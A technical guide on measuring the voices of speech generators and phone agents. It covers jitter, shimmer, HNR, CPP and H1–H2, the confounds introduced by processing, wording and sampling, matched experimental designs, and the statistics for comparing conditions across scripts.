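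If the levels of all the files agree to within a tenth of a decibel, a script has probably scaled each file to a common level. An evaluator can't recover the original levels from the files, but can still compare the levels of words within a file, because multiplying the whole file by one number doesn't change the ratio between them. An automatic compressor, which turns quiet moments up and loud ones down, would change that ratio. Scaling also preserves the balance of frequencies. People who raise their voices put relatively more energy into the high frequencies, so a soft voice that a script has turned up may still sound soft.

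### Measures of voice quality

Jitter and shimmer measure how much successive cycles of the voice differ. If T_i is the length of cycle i and A_i its amplitude, then:

jitter = 100 · average of |T_i − T_{i+1}| / average of T_i

shimmer = 100 · average of |A_i − A_{i+1}| / average of A_i

A voice whose cycles alternate between 5.0 and 5.1 milliseconds has a jitter of 0.1/5.05 ≈ 2%. If its amplitudes alternate between 1.0 and 0.9, its shimmer is about 10.5%. Rough or creaky voices tend to score high on both. Breathy voices do too, partly because noise makes it harder for the software to find where each cycle starts.

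Clinicians usually take these measures from a steady vowel. An ordinary sentence adds variation unrelated to roughness, so livelier intonation can make a voice seem rougher. For example, if a perfectly regular voice rises from 200 to 250 Hz in 0.2 seconds, each of its 45 or so cycles is about 0.02 milliseconds shorter than the last, which gives a jitter of 0.5%.

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the energy of the part of the sound that repeats with the energy of the part that doesn't:

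HNR = 10 · log10(repeating energy / noise energy)

The harmonics-to-noise ratio is about 20 dB when 99% of the energy is in the repeating part of the signal, and 9.5 dB when 90% is. Breath, irregular cycles and background noise all lower it.

Cepstral peak prominence (CPP) measures regularity without locating individual cycles, which makes it better suited to running speech. The program calculates the spectrum of a short frame. The spectrum of a regular voice at 200 Hz has peaks at its harmonics, 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. The program then takes the spectrum of that spectrum, where the even spacing shows up as one peak at 5 milliseconds, the period of the voice. CPP is the height of this peak in decibels above a straight line fitted to the values around it. CPP is high in a clear voice and lower in breathy and creaky speech.

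H1–H2 is the level of the first harmonic, at the fundamental frequency, minus the level of the second, and it can distinguish breathy from creaky voice. In breathy voice, the vocal folds stay open for more of each cycle and the first harmonic dominates, so H1–H2 rises. H1–H2 falls in creaky voice because the folds usually stay closed for longer. H1–A3 compares the first harmonic with the strongest harmonic near the third resonance of the vocal tract, at roughly 2,500 Hz, and usually moves in the same direction as H1–H2.

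Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Phonation*, used these relationships to convert synthetic speech from one voice quality to another. Their settings, in standard deviations from the average of a speech corpus, show the expected pattern:

| Voice quality | CPP (smoothed) | H1–H2 | H1–A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Breathy | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Creaky | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |

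Cepstral peak prominence (CPP) alone can hardly separate breathy voice from creaky voice, so an evaluator who measured only CPP might miss, for example, that a model uses a breathier voice when continuing women's speech than when continuing men's.

Pitch-tracking errors distort H1–H2. If the tracker reports 100 Hz for a 200 Hz voice, the software looks for the first harmonic at 100 Hz, where there is almost no energy, and mistakes the real first harmonic for the second. H1–H2 becomes strongly negative, and the voice looks creaky. The vowel also affects H1–H2, because a resonance near either harmonic strengthens that harmonic. Comparing recordings of the same script removes most of the vowel's effect.

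### Detecting synthetic speech with six features

*Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such measures can distinguish synthetic from human speech. The researchers used Praat to calculate jitter, shimmer, and the mean and standard deviation of F0 and HNR in successive windows of each clip. A neural network then classified the clip as human or fake from the resulting sequence. They trained the network on about 25,000 clips from ASVspoof 2021, a public collection, and tested it on about 612,000. The fake clips in the test set were made with more than 100 methods.

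The detector was right on 93% of the test clips, but 96% of those clips were fake, so a program that called every clip fake would have done better. Warren and colleagues also report an equal error rate of 24.7%, which means that when the threshold is set to misjudge the same share of human and fake clips, the detector misjudges about a quarter of each. Four standard detectors had equal error rates between 22.4% and 25.6%, so the six features did about as well as much more detailed descriptions of the sound.

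The published recall of 0.66 is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify which class it refers to. If it's an average over both classes, which fits the other figures, the detector recognised about 95% of the fakes but only a little over a third of the human clips. Its equal error rate also rose from 4.0% on the training clips to 10.5% on a validation set of new clips from the same speakers.

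Jitter, shimmer and mean F0 influenced the network's decisions most. In the moments that most influenced the network, human clips had lower jitter and shimmer on average, and a higher mean F0, than fake clips. This is a reason not to judge a voice assistant by norms for human speakers, since a synthetic voice may have high jitter in every condition. Warren and colleagues also avoided Praat's default pitch settings, which assume a human speaker, and trained 2,200 networks to find better ones, so evaluators need to report their settings for these measures too.

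### Standard feature sets

When researchers choose their own features and settings, their results may not be comparable. In 2016, Florian Eyben and colleagues published a standard list of features called eGeMAPS, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set. The program openSMILE calculates these features, returning 88 numbers for each recording. They include averages and measures of spread for pitch in semitones, estimated perceived loudness, jitter, shimmer, HNR, H1–H2, H1–A3, resonances and the balance of high and low frequencies.

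openSMILE doesn't receive a transcript, so eGeMAPS doesn't include speech rate in words. Its nearest substitutes are the number of loudness peaks and of voiced stretches per second. It reports the average length of unvoiced stretches, but these include sounds such as "s" as well as pauses. Most of its 88 features summarise the whole clip, so they can show that the pitch varied more but not that it jumped on a particular word, such as "tonight". eGeMAPS also leaves out CPP. An evaluator who tests all 88 features at the usual 5% level should expect about four false positives even if the two conditions are identical.

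eGeMAPS works well as a first survey, or for comparison with other studies. To test a specific claim, such as that an agent pauses before the price, measuring that pause directly is better.

### What processing does to the measurements

A recording may pass through several steps between the model and the measurement. The table lists the expected effects of these steps, based on how each measure works.

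| Step | Rate and pauses | Level | Voice quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bitrate compression | Little change, apart from a short silence that some formats add at the start | Little change | Noise and high harmonics change, which makes HNR, CPP and shimmer unreliable |
| Resampling to 8,000 samples a second | No change | Slight fall, as sound above 4,000 Hz disappears | HNR tends to rise as high-frequency breath noise disappears; jitter becomes less precise; H1–H2 stays the same |
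| Trimming silence | Speech rate rises; articulation rate stays the same | Whole-file level rises | Little change, unless trimming removes a soft breathy or creaky ending |

Silence at the ends of a file can lower the measured speech rate. If an API adds half a second of silence before and after the 12-second reply, and the evaluator divides by the length of the file, the rate falls from 150 to 138 words a minute. This is the same difference that the bank's tester took for condescension. The evaluator can avoid this error by timing from the start of the first word to the end of the last.

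Resampling to a lower rate makes jitter measurements less precise because the software has to locate each cycle between samples. At 16,000 samples a second, one sample lasts 1.25% of a 5-millisecond cycle, and at 8,000 it lasts 2.5%. Programs that interpolate between samples can locate cycles more precisely than this. Traditional telephone lines distort H1–H2 more, because they pass only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes most of the first harmonic of a 200 Hz voice.

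*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) measured how MP3 compression affects how natural speech sounds to listeners. Fifteen Japanese speakers rated the naturalness of recordings from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.49 for the originals to 2.24 at 16 kilobits a second and 1.43 at 8. These bitrates are extremely low, and the ratings don't show which acoustic features changed.

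The same study gives a reason not to check processed files with automatic quality scores. When the researchers gave the wrong pitch accent to 80–90% of the phrases in synthetic Japanese speech, the human rating fell from 4.00 to 2.16, but the scores from six automatic models each changed by no more than 0.1. This may be partly because the models weren't trained on Japanese speech, but a file could still get a good score after processing had clearly spoiled its prosody.

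Neural codecs are harder to avoid, because the decoder that turns a model's audio tokens into sound is usually part of one. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (Ballier, Saloev and colleagues, 2026) examined Mimi, the codec of the conversational model Moshi. The first of Mimi's several codebooks mainly tracked the speech sounds, while prosody correlated moderately with the others. If a developer dropped some of the later codebooks to save computing time, the words might stay clear while the delivery changed.

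Little evidence exists on which acoustic features codecs distort. *AffectCodec* (2026) shows that two popular codecs, DAC and EnCodec, broke up the smooth patterns of natural speech below 800 Hz, the region that contains F0 and the first harmonics. But the comparison was visual and came from the developers of a competing codec. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) compares seven codecs on measures that include pitch error, intelligibility and speaker identity, but not jitter, HNR or H1–H2.

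Like pitch-tracking errors, codec distortion largely cancels when two conditions are compared, unless it is worse in one of them, for example because the codec smooths out the irregular cycles of creak. Evaluators can check any processing step they control by measuring the original and processed files and comparing the change in each condition. If shimmer rises by 1 percentage point in the ordinary condition and 3 in the creaky one, the processing has added 2 points to the difference between them.

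## What else can change the voice between two conditions?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a phone agent speaks 6% more slowly when it refuses a request than when it answers one. Even if the measurement is accurate, refusing may not have caused the slowdown. The refusals contain different words, and the agent may also have spoken them later in the conversation, in a slightly different voice or after a model update. The evaluator can remove or expose most of these possible confounds when making the recordings.

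### Different words

A refusal can have a lower measured speech rate than an answer even when the agent's manner of speaking is the same. Suppose the agent always speaks five syllables a second and pauses for 0.3 seconds at each punctuation mark inside a reply. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has nine syllables and one comma, so it takes 1.8 seconds of speech plus one pause, and its speech rate is 9/2.1 ≈ 4.3 syllables a second. An answer with 45 syllables and three pauses takes 9.9 seconds, or about 4.5 syllables a second, so the refusal is about 6% slower.

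Words affect pitch too. English speakers often raise their pitch at the end of a yes/no question, so an answer that ends with "Is there anything else?" may end at a higher pitch than a refusal that doesn't. Pitch also tends to fall over the course of a sentence, which can give long and short sentences different averages. People say "ee" and "oo" at a slightly higher pitch than "ah", so the vowels in a script affect its mean F0. A model trained on human speech may reproduce all of these patterns.

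Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, estimated how much the words reveal about prosody in English audiobooks. They measured the loudness, duration, pitch contour and following pause of each word, then trained language models to predict these from the text. Their measure was mutual information:

MI(prosody; text) = H(prosody) − H(prosody | text)

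H(prosody) is the uncertainty about a feature before seeing the text, and H(prosody | text) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The text reduced the uncertainty considerably for all of these features, but did not eliminate it for any of them. Two different texts should therefore sound somewhat different even if one narrator reads both in the same mood.

The same seems to hold for synthetic speech. In *Location Matters*, Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) trained a text-to-speech system to follow two written descriptions, one of the voice and one of the speaking style. When they kept both descriptions fixed and changed only the text to be spoken, the measured style varied almost as much as when they changed the style description.

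The condition itself can also change the model's words. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports that the length of some models' replies depends on the accent and perceived gender of the user's voice. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told speech-to-speech models to speak fast or slowly. In the first reply, Gemini Live used fewer words when told to speak fast, while GPT-4o used as many or more and said them in less time. Comparing Gemini Live's speaking rates therefore partly means comparing different texts.

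*Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech-to-speech models, both on tasks that fixed their words and on tasks that let them choose. The models heard passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral topics, read by male and female synthetic voices in three languages. Liu and colleagues tested whether the topic affected how feminine the model's own voice sounded, and whether that effect depended on the voice it had heard. When the models repeated the passages word for word, none of the 15 tests for such a dependence, one per model and language, was significant. Across all tasks, 4 of 40 tests were significant at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. All four came from summaries or translations, in which the models chose the words. Two were from Gemini's summaries in English and Spanish, where the topic affected whether the model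 said "he" or "she". Liu and colleagues think those words may have changed the acoustic measurements.

This is modest evidence that the words were responsible. Each combination of language, topic and voice had only ten passages, and three of the five models could produce only one voice, which made a null result likely.

### A different speaker

Selecting a preset doesn't guarantee the same voice. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My TTS Voice Change to completely different voice for one response! Weird*, a user reports that a text-to-speech model spoke a single reply in a completely different voice. The instruction for that reply included the phrase "low growling menace". This is an anecdote, but researchers have measured smaller shifts.

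Lindevelt and colleagues compared recordings using speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from recordings, with similar lists for recordings of the same speaker. When they changed only the style description, the average distance between embeddings from one network was 0.23 to 0.25, depending on the version of their system. When they changed the voice description instead, it was about 0.35. Changing the style therefore changed the apparent speaker about two thirds as much as requesting a new speaker did. Some of the distance between styles probably comes from random sampling. A written description also leaves more room for variation than a preset, so commercial presets may well change less with style.

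The type of input can also change which speaker the model sounds like. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-Omni that its developers had trained further on new voices. This version answered typed English questions in the intended voice, but answered some spoken ones in the voice of a Chinese speaker from the extra training data. The original model used the same voice for both. An evaluator who compared spoken with typed questions on the retrained version could find a large difference in pitch that came entirely from the change of speaker.

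Some systems change voice even when the instructions stay the same. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) used a speech generator whose voice changed from one request to the next. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) describes gradual shifts in voice within a single recording and detects them by comparing the embeddings of overlapping segments.

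In systems that copy a voice from a short reference recording, the choice of recording can also change the voice. *Enhancing Conversational TTS with Cascaded Prompting and ICL-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recordings of one person from different sessions can differ in volume and timbre. The average effect on intonation may be small. In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026), the standard deviation of F0 was 3.67 semitones with randomly chosen reference recordings, and three ways of choosing better ones lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.07 semitones. But those are averages over 400 test recordings, and two references could differ by more, so it's safest to use the same one in every condition.

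The evaluator can look for a switch of speaker by calculating the similarity between the embeddings of each output and a reference recording of the voice, comparing the scores across the two conditions, and listening to the outputs with the lowest scores. Excluding every low-scoring output is risky because prosody also affects the embeddings, so a strict cut-off could remove the most expressive recordings from one condition and none from the other. If the condition does make the model switch speakers, that is worth reporting as a change of speaker rather than of prosody.

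### The wording and position of the instruction

An instruction often describes more changes than the evaluator means to make. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) wanted a speech generator to vary speed, loudness and pitch variation independently. Their instruction for slow, soft and flat speech specified a dragging tempo, a voice almost like mumbling to oneself, and no emotion. Mumbling suggests indistinct consonants, and "no emotion" could affect voice quality. They found no systematic differences in H1–H2 or the harmonics-to-noise ratio, but acknowledge that features they didn't measure may have varied.

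When they asked for flat pitch, they also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. This made it easier to get suitable recordings, but it would be a confound in a test of the instruction itself, because either the instruction or the lower temperature could have flattened the pitch.

With only one wording per condition, an evaluator can't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the phrasing. Lindevelt and colleagues compared four versions of their system, first with style descriptions in a fixed format and then with 20 handwritten sentence templates. The statistic for the difference in style variation between the versions fell from 411 with the fixed format to 64 with the templates. Using several paraphrases of similar length per condition gives a better idea of whether a result will hold for other wordings.

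The position of an instruction can also change the voice. Lin and colleagues placed style instructions either in the user's first message or in the system prompt. When the user's message told GPT-4o to speak slowly, all of its first replies were slower than its neutral reading of the same words. When the instruction was in the system prompt, only 56% were slower, compared with 50% expected by chance. An evaluator should keep the instruction in the same place in every condition. If an instruction in the system prompt has no effect on the voice, the model may not have followed it.

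### Sampling, earlier turns and updates

Using the same random seed in both conditions doesn't remove the chance differences between renditions. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used for sampling, but a different instruction changes the probabilities of the audio tokens, so the same numbers can select different tokens. Once one token differs, all the later ones can differ too. The evaluator therefore needs several renditions per script and condition to see how much the voice varies by chance.

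Earlier turns in the conversation can also change the voice. Lin and colleagues gave each model one style instruction at the start of a conversation, then measured four replies to a simulated user. They used ten styles and 100 topics. When they told GPT-4o mini to sound sad, an automatic classifier labelled 85% of its first replies as sad, 32% of its second, 18% of its third and 9% of its fourth. GPT-4o followed an instruction to speak slowly in 100% of first replies and 87% of fourth replies.

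The models could usually still state the instruction when asked. When asked to restate it before each later reply, GPT-4o mini had an average drop for sadness of 30 percentage points instead of 65. The earlier conversation clearly affected the delivery, so if an evaluator takes answers from the first turn and refusals from the fourth, the difference may come from the turn. A new session for each recording avoids this. If the test needs a conversation, both conditions should have the same history and use the same turn.

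Model updates are harder to notice, because a provider may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the evaluator records all the answers one week and all the refusals the next, a voice change caused by an update in between can look like an effect of refusing. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing dated versions, such as gpt-4o-audio-preview-2025-06-03. When no dated version exists, the evaluator can record the conditions in random order, so that an update affects both about equally. Recording the same few test sentences at regular intervals can also show when the voice changed.

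### Recordings that fail

A model may return no audio, skip words or keep generating sound after the script has ended. Evaluators normally discard such recordings, which can bias the comparison if one condition fails more often. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-4o sometimes returned only text. With the added recall questions, it produced usable speech for 85 of 100 conversations in the sad style and 99 of 100 in the fast style, after up to three retries. For GPT-4o mini without the recall questions, the researchers list 89 slow and 99 fast conversations, but their published percentages fit 99 and 100 better, so that gap may be a misprint.

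Suppose the 85 usable recordings average 150 words a minute, and the 15 missing ones would have averaged 120. The true average is 0.85 × 150 + 0.15 × 120 = 145.5, so leaving out the missing recordings overstates the rate by 3%. The evaluator can't know the missing values, but can calculate limits. If the missing recordings could plausibly average anywhere from 100 to 200 words a minute, the true average lies between 142.5 and 157.5. If the difference from the other condition is still there at both limits, the missing recordings can't explain it.

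*Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS* (2025) made five renditions of each input and kept the group only if all five matched the text word for word. An evaluator comparing conditions can adapt this rule by removing a script from every condition if its speech doesn't match the text in any one of them. The conditions then contain the same scripts, but the result may not apply to scripts that were hard to read.

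Choosing the best outputs causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues generated 100 candidates for each sentence and condition, then selected recordings in which the intended feature differed strongly and the other features differed little. Before selection, the standard deviation of F0 averaged 39.7 Hz for "dynamic" pitch and 35.0 Hz for "flat" pitch. These averages were only about 0.3 standard deviations apart, measured against a spread that includes differences between sentences. After selection, they were 1.14 standard deviations apart. The selected recordings suit the study's purpose of testing how listeners respond to each feature, but they would greatly exaggerate how well the instruction works on a typical output.

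### A matched design

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a subscription company's phone agent speaks differently to customers who want to leave. A matched test might use 20 scripts, such as "You can still cancel tonight", with the same voice and system throughout. The evaluator records each script five times under each of six conditions, for a total of 600 recordings.

| Condition | Added instruction | Purpose |
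|---|---|---|
| Leaving | "The customer wants to cancel." | The condition under study |
| Staying | "The customer wants to renew." | The comparison |
| None | None | Baseline |
| Neutral | "The customer is on the phone." | Shows the effect of adding an ordinary instruction |
| Nonsense | "The customer is a florbish caller." | Shows the effect of a meaningless description |
| Positive | "Speak more slowly." | Shows whether the test can detect a real change |

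If "leaving" changes the voice compared with no instruction, but the neutral and nonsense instructions do too, the change may come from the extra text. If neither "leaving" nor the positive control, "Speak more slowly", shows an effect, the test may not be able to detect changes at all. If the positive control does show an effect, that only establishes that the test can detect changes of about that size or larger. Made-up words may also have associations (many people associate "bouba" with roundness), so it's better to use several.

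A program should shuffle all 600 requests and start a new session for each. It should store the original audio with the full prompt, model version, voice, temperature and time. The evaluator then checks each transcript against its script and processes every file in the same way, because uneven compression or loudness adjustment can itself create a difference between the conditions.

If the test also plays synthetic user speech to the model, those recordings need checking. A synthesiser might read a passage about nursing in a softer voice, which would build the stereotype into the input. Liu and colleagues checked all 180 of their input recordings for this problem. Two automatic classifiers identified the intended gender of every voice, and within each voice the topic had no significant effect on a combined measure of femininity.

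Fixed scripts make the comparison cleaner but less realistic. A speech-to-speech model asked to read a sentence aloud may not pressure a customer as it would in its own reply. An evaluator can run both tests, using fixed scripts to isolate delivery and free replies to measure what customers would hear.

### When the words have to differ

Refusals and answers can't use the same script, but they may share a phrase, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" at the end. Comparing only that phrase holds most of the words fixed. This works only if any coldness is still audible there and the sentence before doesn't affect how the phrase is spoken.

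Another option is to have the same model read each transcript again in a neutral way. Lin and colleagues did this to judge speed and volume, asking the model to act as a text-to-speech system and read the text at a normal volume. For refusals and answers, the evaluator can subtract the neutral readings:

effect = (refusal − refusal re-read) − (answer − answer re-read)

Suppose refusals average 140 words a minute in conversation and 150 when re-read, while answers average 165 and 170. Refusals are slower than answers by 25 words a minute in conversation and by 20 when re-read. Compared with their re-readings, refusals are 10 words a minute slower in conversation and answers are 5 slower, so the effect is −10 − (−5) = −5 words a minute.

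The subtraction assumes that the words affect speed by the same amount in conversation and in reading, and that the second reading is neutral. If an apologetic text makes the model sound apologetic both times, the subtraction also removes that tone.

Subtracting both readings is important because conversation and reading may differ in speed regardless of the instruction. When Lin and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni to speak slowly, 76% of its fourth replies were slower than the neutral readings, but when they told it to speak fast, only 27% were faster. Its later replies were mostly slower than the readings under either instruction, so the 76% doesn't by itself show that the model followed the instruction to speak slowly.

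The evaluator can also include the text in a regression, for example:

speech rate = a + b · refusal + c · syllables + d · punctuation marks + e · question + error

Here "refusal" is 1 for refusals and 0 for answers, so b is the difference that remains after accounting for the other features. The estimate is reliable only if the equation includes the features that matter and describes their effects correctly. The two groups also need to overlap in these features. If every refusal has fewer than 12 syllables and every answer has more than 40, the estimate relies on a guess about how a long refusal would sound. Prosody predicted from the whole text, as in Wolf and colleagues' work, could replace the simple counts. But their models were trained on human audiobook readings, so the evaluator would need to retrain them on neutral speech from the voice under test.

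All of these methods try to measure delivery apart from the words, but an evaluator sometimes wants to know their combined effect. If an agent gives wordier, slower replies to customers with one accent, those customers hear slower speech, whatever the reason. The unadjusted difference describes what they hear, and adjusting for the words helps explain it, so both results are worth reporting.

### An audit of three speech generators

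Zhou and Wu used a matched design to test what changes when someone asks for a "deep", "bright" or "rough" voice. They tested CosyVoice3, VoxCPM2 and Fish-Speech-S2, three systems that copy a voice from a reference recording. Each system read ten English texts in six voices, with three random seeds and eleven conditions, for a total of 5,940 recordings. The conditions were a neutral baseline, four controls and six voice descriptors. The main analysis left out three of the descriptors, "warm", "young" and "professional", because they have no clear acoustic definition.

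The researchers paired each recording with the baseline that had the same system, voice, text and seed, then subtracted the baseline's measurements. They measured F0, speaking rate, duration, RMS level, spectral centroid (the average frequency weighted by energy), spectral roll-off (the frequency below which 85% of the energy lies), spectral flatness and zero-crossing rate (how often the wave crosses zero). The last two tend to be higher in noisy sounds.

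Before the final evaluation, Zhou and Wu chose two target features for each descriptor. "Deep" should lower F0 and the roll-off, "bright" should raise the centroid and the roll-off, and "rough" should raise the flatness and the zero-crossing rate. The other six features counted as off-target. To combine different units, they divided each change by a fixed scale, such as 3 semitones for F0, 450 Hz for the roll-off and 1 second for duration. The target score is the average scaled change in the expected direction:

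T = ½ · (s₁ · Δz₁/a₁ + s₂ · Δz₂/a₂)

Δz is the change in a feature, a is the feature's scale, and s is 1 if the feature should rise and −1 if it should fall. A "deep" recording with F0 lower by 1.5 semitones and roll-off lower by 225 Hz scores ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

A recording counted as clearly responsive if its score exceeded a threshold based on the variation between baseline recordings with different seeds. An off-target change counted as substantial if it reached half the scale (0.5 seconds for duration or 24 words a minute for speaking rate). Each row of the table covers 180 pairs.

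| System | Descriptor | Moved in the expected direction | Clearly responsive | Responsive recordings with a substantial off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice3 | Deep | 84.4% | 32 | 93.8% |
| CosyVoice3 | Bright | 71.1% | 99 | 89.9% |
| CosyVoice3 | Rough | 44.4% | 57 | 87.7% |
| VoxCPM2 | Deep | 77.2% | 24 | 95.8% |
| VoxCPM2 | Bright | 47.8% | 55 | 87.3% |
| VoxCPM2 | Rough | 53.9% | 51 | 94.1% |
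| Fish-Speech-S2 | Deep | 71.1% | 2 | 100% |
| Fish-Speech-S2 | Bright | 48.9% | 55 | 54.5% |
| Fish-Speech-S2 | Rough | 49.4% | 53 | 81.1% |

Across settings, between 54.5% and 95.8% of responsive recordings had a substantial off-target change, excluding the setting with only two responsive recordings. In CosyVoice3, "deep" changed the speaking rate, duration, level and centroid as well as the pitch. In VoxCPM2, "deep" lowered the level. Failed recordings are unlikely to explain these changes, since at least 99.4% of outputs preserved the content in every setting. Average similarity to the reference speaker was between 0.82 and 0.90.

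The table also shows why random variation matters. With Fish-Speech-S2, "deep" lowered the pitch in 71% of pairs, but only 2 of 180 recordings passed the threshold for a clear response. This is partly because the threshold applies to pitch and roll-off together, while the 71% is for pitch alone.

Zhou and Wu's definition of off-target changes makes some of them almost inevitable. The centroid usually falls when the roll-off does, but only the roll-off is a target for "deep", so the centroid's fall counts as off-target. A slower reading of the same text also takes longer, so one change in tempo can count as two off-target changes. Zhou and Wu acknowledge these correlations and warn against treating the number of shifted features as the number of separate changes in the voice.

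A more serious doubt about the descriptors is that, in CosyVoice3 and VoxCPM2, many of the side effects of "deep" may come from adding any instruction at all. The positive control, the request for lower pitch, worked in all three systems. But a neutral reading instruction also shifted five of the eight features in CosyVoice3 and seven in VoxCPM2, and a nonsense descriptor shifted five in each. "Deep" shifted five of the six off-target features in CosyVoice3 and four in VoxCPM2. Comparing "deep" directly with the neutral instruction would show how many of these shifts are specific to the word. The evidence is clearer for Fish-Speech-S2, where the neutral instruction shifted nothing, the nonsense descriptor shifted two features and "deep" shifted three off-target ones.

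Zhou and Wu also asked ten people to listen to 45 of the pairs. The listeners heard the requested change in 51% of pairs and some other change in 51%, but both in only 22%, so at least some of the off-target changes were audible.

The researchers then generated three candidates per request and chose one that had the requested quality with few other changes. The share of requests with an output that passed all the checks rose from 4.8% to 14.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from having three candidates, since choosing the one with the strongest target response did almost as well, at 14.1%. Also considering other changes when choosing did reduce the average off-target change, from 0.344 to 0.276 on the common scale.

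The range of 54.5% to 95.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two baseline recordings differ by as much. Zhou and Wu used baseline variation to set the threshold for the target features but don't report a comparable rate for off-target changes. If sampling alone gave each of the six off-target features an independent 20% chance of a substantial change, about 74% of recordings (1 − 0.8⁶) would have at least one. The features are in fact correlated, which would probably lower that figure. The shifts in the averages are better evidence of side effects, because random differences between renditions tend to cancel out over many requests.

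## When is a difference between conditions statistically significant?

Suppose that in the matched test of the subscription company's phone agent, which has 20 scripts and five renditions of each per condition, pitch averages 0.6 semitones lower in the "leaving" condition than in the "staying" one. The evaluator has to work out how large a gap to expect by chance. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A correct p-value depends on the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent observation, and the 200 recordings in this comparison come from only 20 scripts.

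### Renditions and scripts

Five renditions of "You can still cancel tonight" share whatever is peculiar to that sentence. Perhaps the model sounds grave whenever it says "cancel" to someone who is leaving. Another 95 renditions would measure that habit more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the model lowers its pitch on other sentences. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent observations is an error called pseudoreplication. The term became common in ecology, and *Pseudoreplication in Phonetic Research* (Winter, 2011) applied it to studies of speech.

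The size of the error depends on two kinds of variation. Let σ be the standard deviation between renditions of the same script in the same condition, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect from script to script. With S scripts and R renditions per script and condition, the variance of the average paired difference is:

variance = τ²/S + 2σ²/(S·R)

An average of R renditions has a variance of σ²/R, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/R. The effect also varies between scripts, which adds τ². Averaging over S scripts divides the total by S. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true average effect.

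The table shows four ways to spend 200 recordings if τ and σ are both 1 semitone.

| Scripts | Renditions per script and condition | Standard error (semitones) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 |

An evaluator who records one script 100 times per condition and treats the renditions as independent will calculate a standard error of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, a seventh of the correct value. If the average effect over all possible scripts is zero, they will still report a significant difference about 78% of the time. With 20 scripts and five renditions of each, treating the 100 pairs of recordings as independent gives a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.26 and a false positive rate of about 20% instead of 5%.

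Recording more renditions of each script helps only a little. With 20 scripts, even an unlimited number of renditions would lower the standard error only from 0.26 to 0.22, while doubling the scripts to 40 lowers it to 0.19. Repeating a script still makes sense when new scripts take a lot of work to write and check. If a script takes as much work as k recordings, the best number of renditions for a fixed amount of work is about (σ/τ)·√k, which is five when σ and τ are equal and k is 25.

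Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same argument about text benchmarks, where several questions often refer to one passage. He recommends calculating the standard error from the groups of related questions, and found that the result could be more than three times as large as when the questions are treated as independent.

The right unit also depends on the claim. If the agent reads the same legal notice on every call, and the evaluator wants to know only how it reads that notice, variation between scripts is irrelevant. The τ² term disappears, and 100 renditions do give a standard error of 0.14.

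### Testing one difference

The simplest valid method is a paired test on script means. The evaluator averages the renditions of each script in each condition and subtracts one average from the other, which leaves one difference per script. If these differences have a mean of d and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is:

t = d / (s/√S)

In the phone agent's case, s should be about √(1 + 2/5) ≈ 1.18 semitones, so t = 0.6/0.26 ≈ 2.3. With 20 scripts, t has to exceed 2.09 for significance at the 5% level, so the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.035). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.15 semitones. The agent's pitch probably falls, but the fall could be tiny or larger than a semitone. The test is unreliable if there are few scripts and one has an extreme difference. The result also applies only to the voice the evaluator recorded.

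A mixed-effects model can handle scripts and voices together. For a recording of script s in voice v, it describes the pitch y as:

y = β₀ + β₁·x + (a_s + b_s·x) + (u_v + w_v·x) + ε

Here x is 1 for "leaving" and 0 for "staying", and β₁ is the average effect, which the evaluator wants to know. The term a_s accounts for some scripts having a higher pitch than others in both conditions. The term b_s is the difference between the effect in script s and the average effect, and its standard deviation is τ. The terms u_v and w_v do the same for voices, and ε is the variation between renditions. Statisticians call a_s and u_v random intercepts, and b_s and w_v random slopes. The software estimates β₁ and the standard deviations of the other terms from all the recordings at once. Politzer-Ahles and Piccinini point out in *On visualizing phonetic data from repeated measures experiments with multiple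 random effects* that such models can use every recording instead of averages and account for variation between speakers and between items.

Leaving out the slopes is an easy mistake. A model with only random intercepts assumes that the condition has the same effect in every script. With 20 scripts, five renditions and one voice, it would give a standard error of about 0.16 instead of 0.26, and almost a quarter of its tests would be false positives. Leaving out the scripts entirely can also produce false positives. In *Accounting for stimulus and participant effects in Event-related potential analyses*, Bürki, Frossard and Renaud (2018) simulated studies of brain responses and found high false-positive rates when the analysis had no random effect for the stimulus, which corresponds to the script here.

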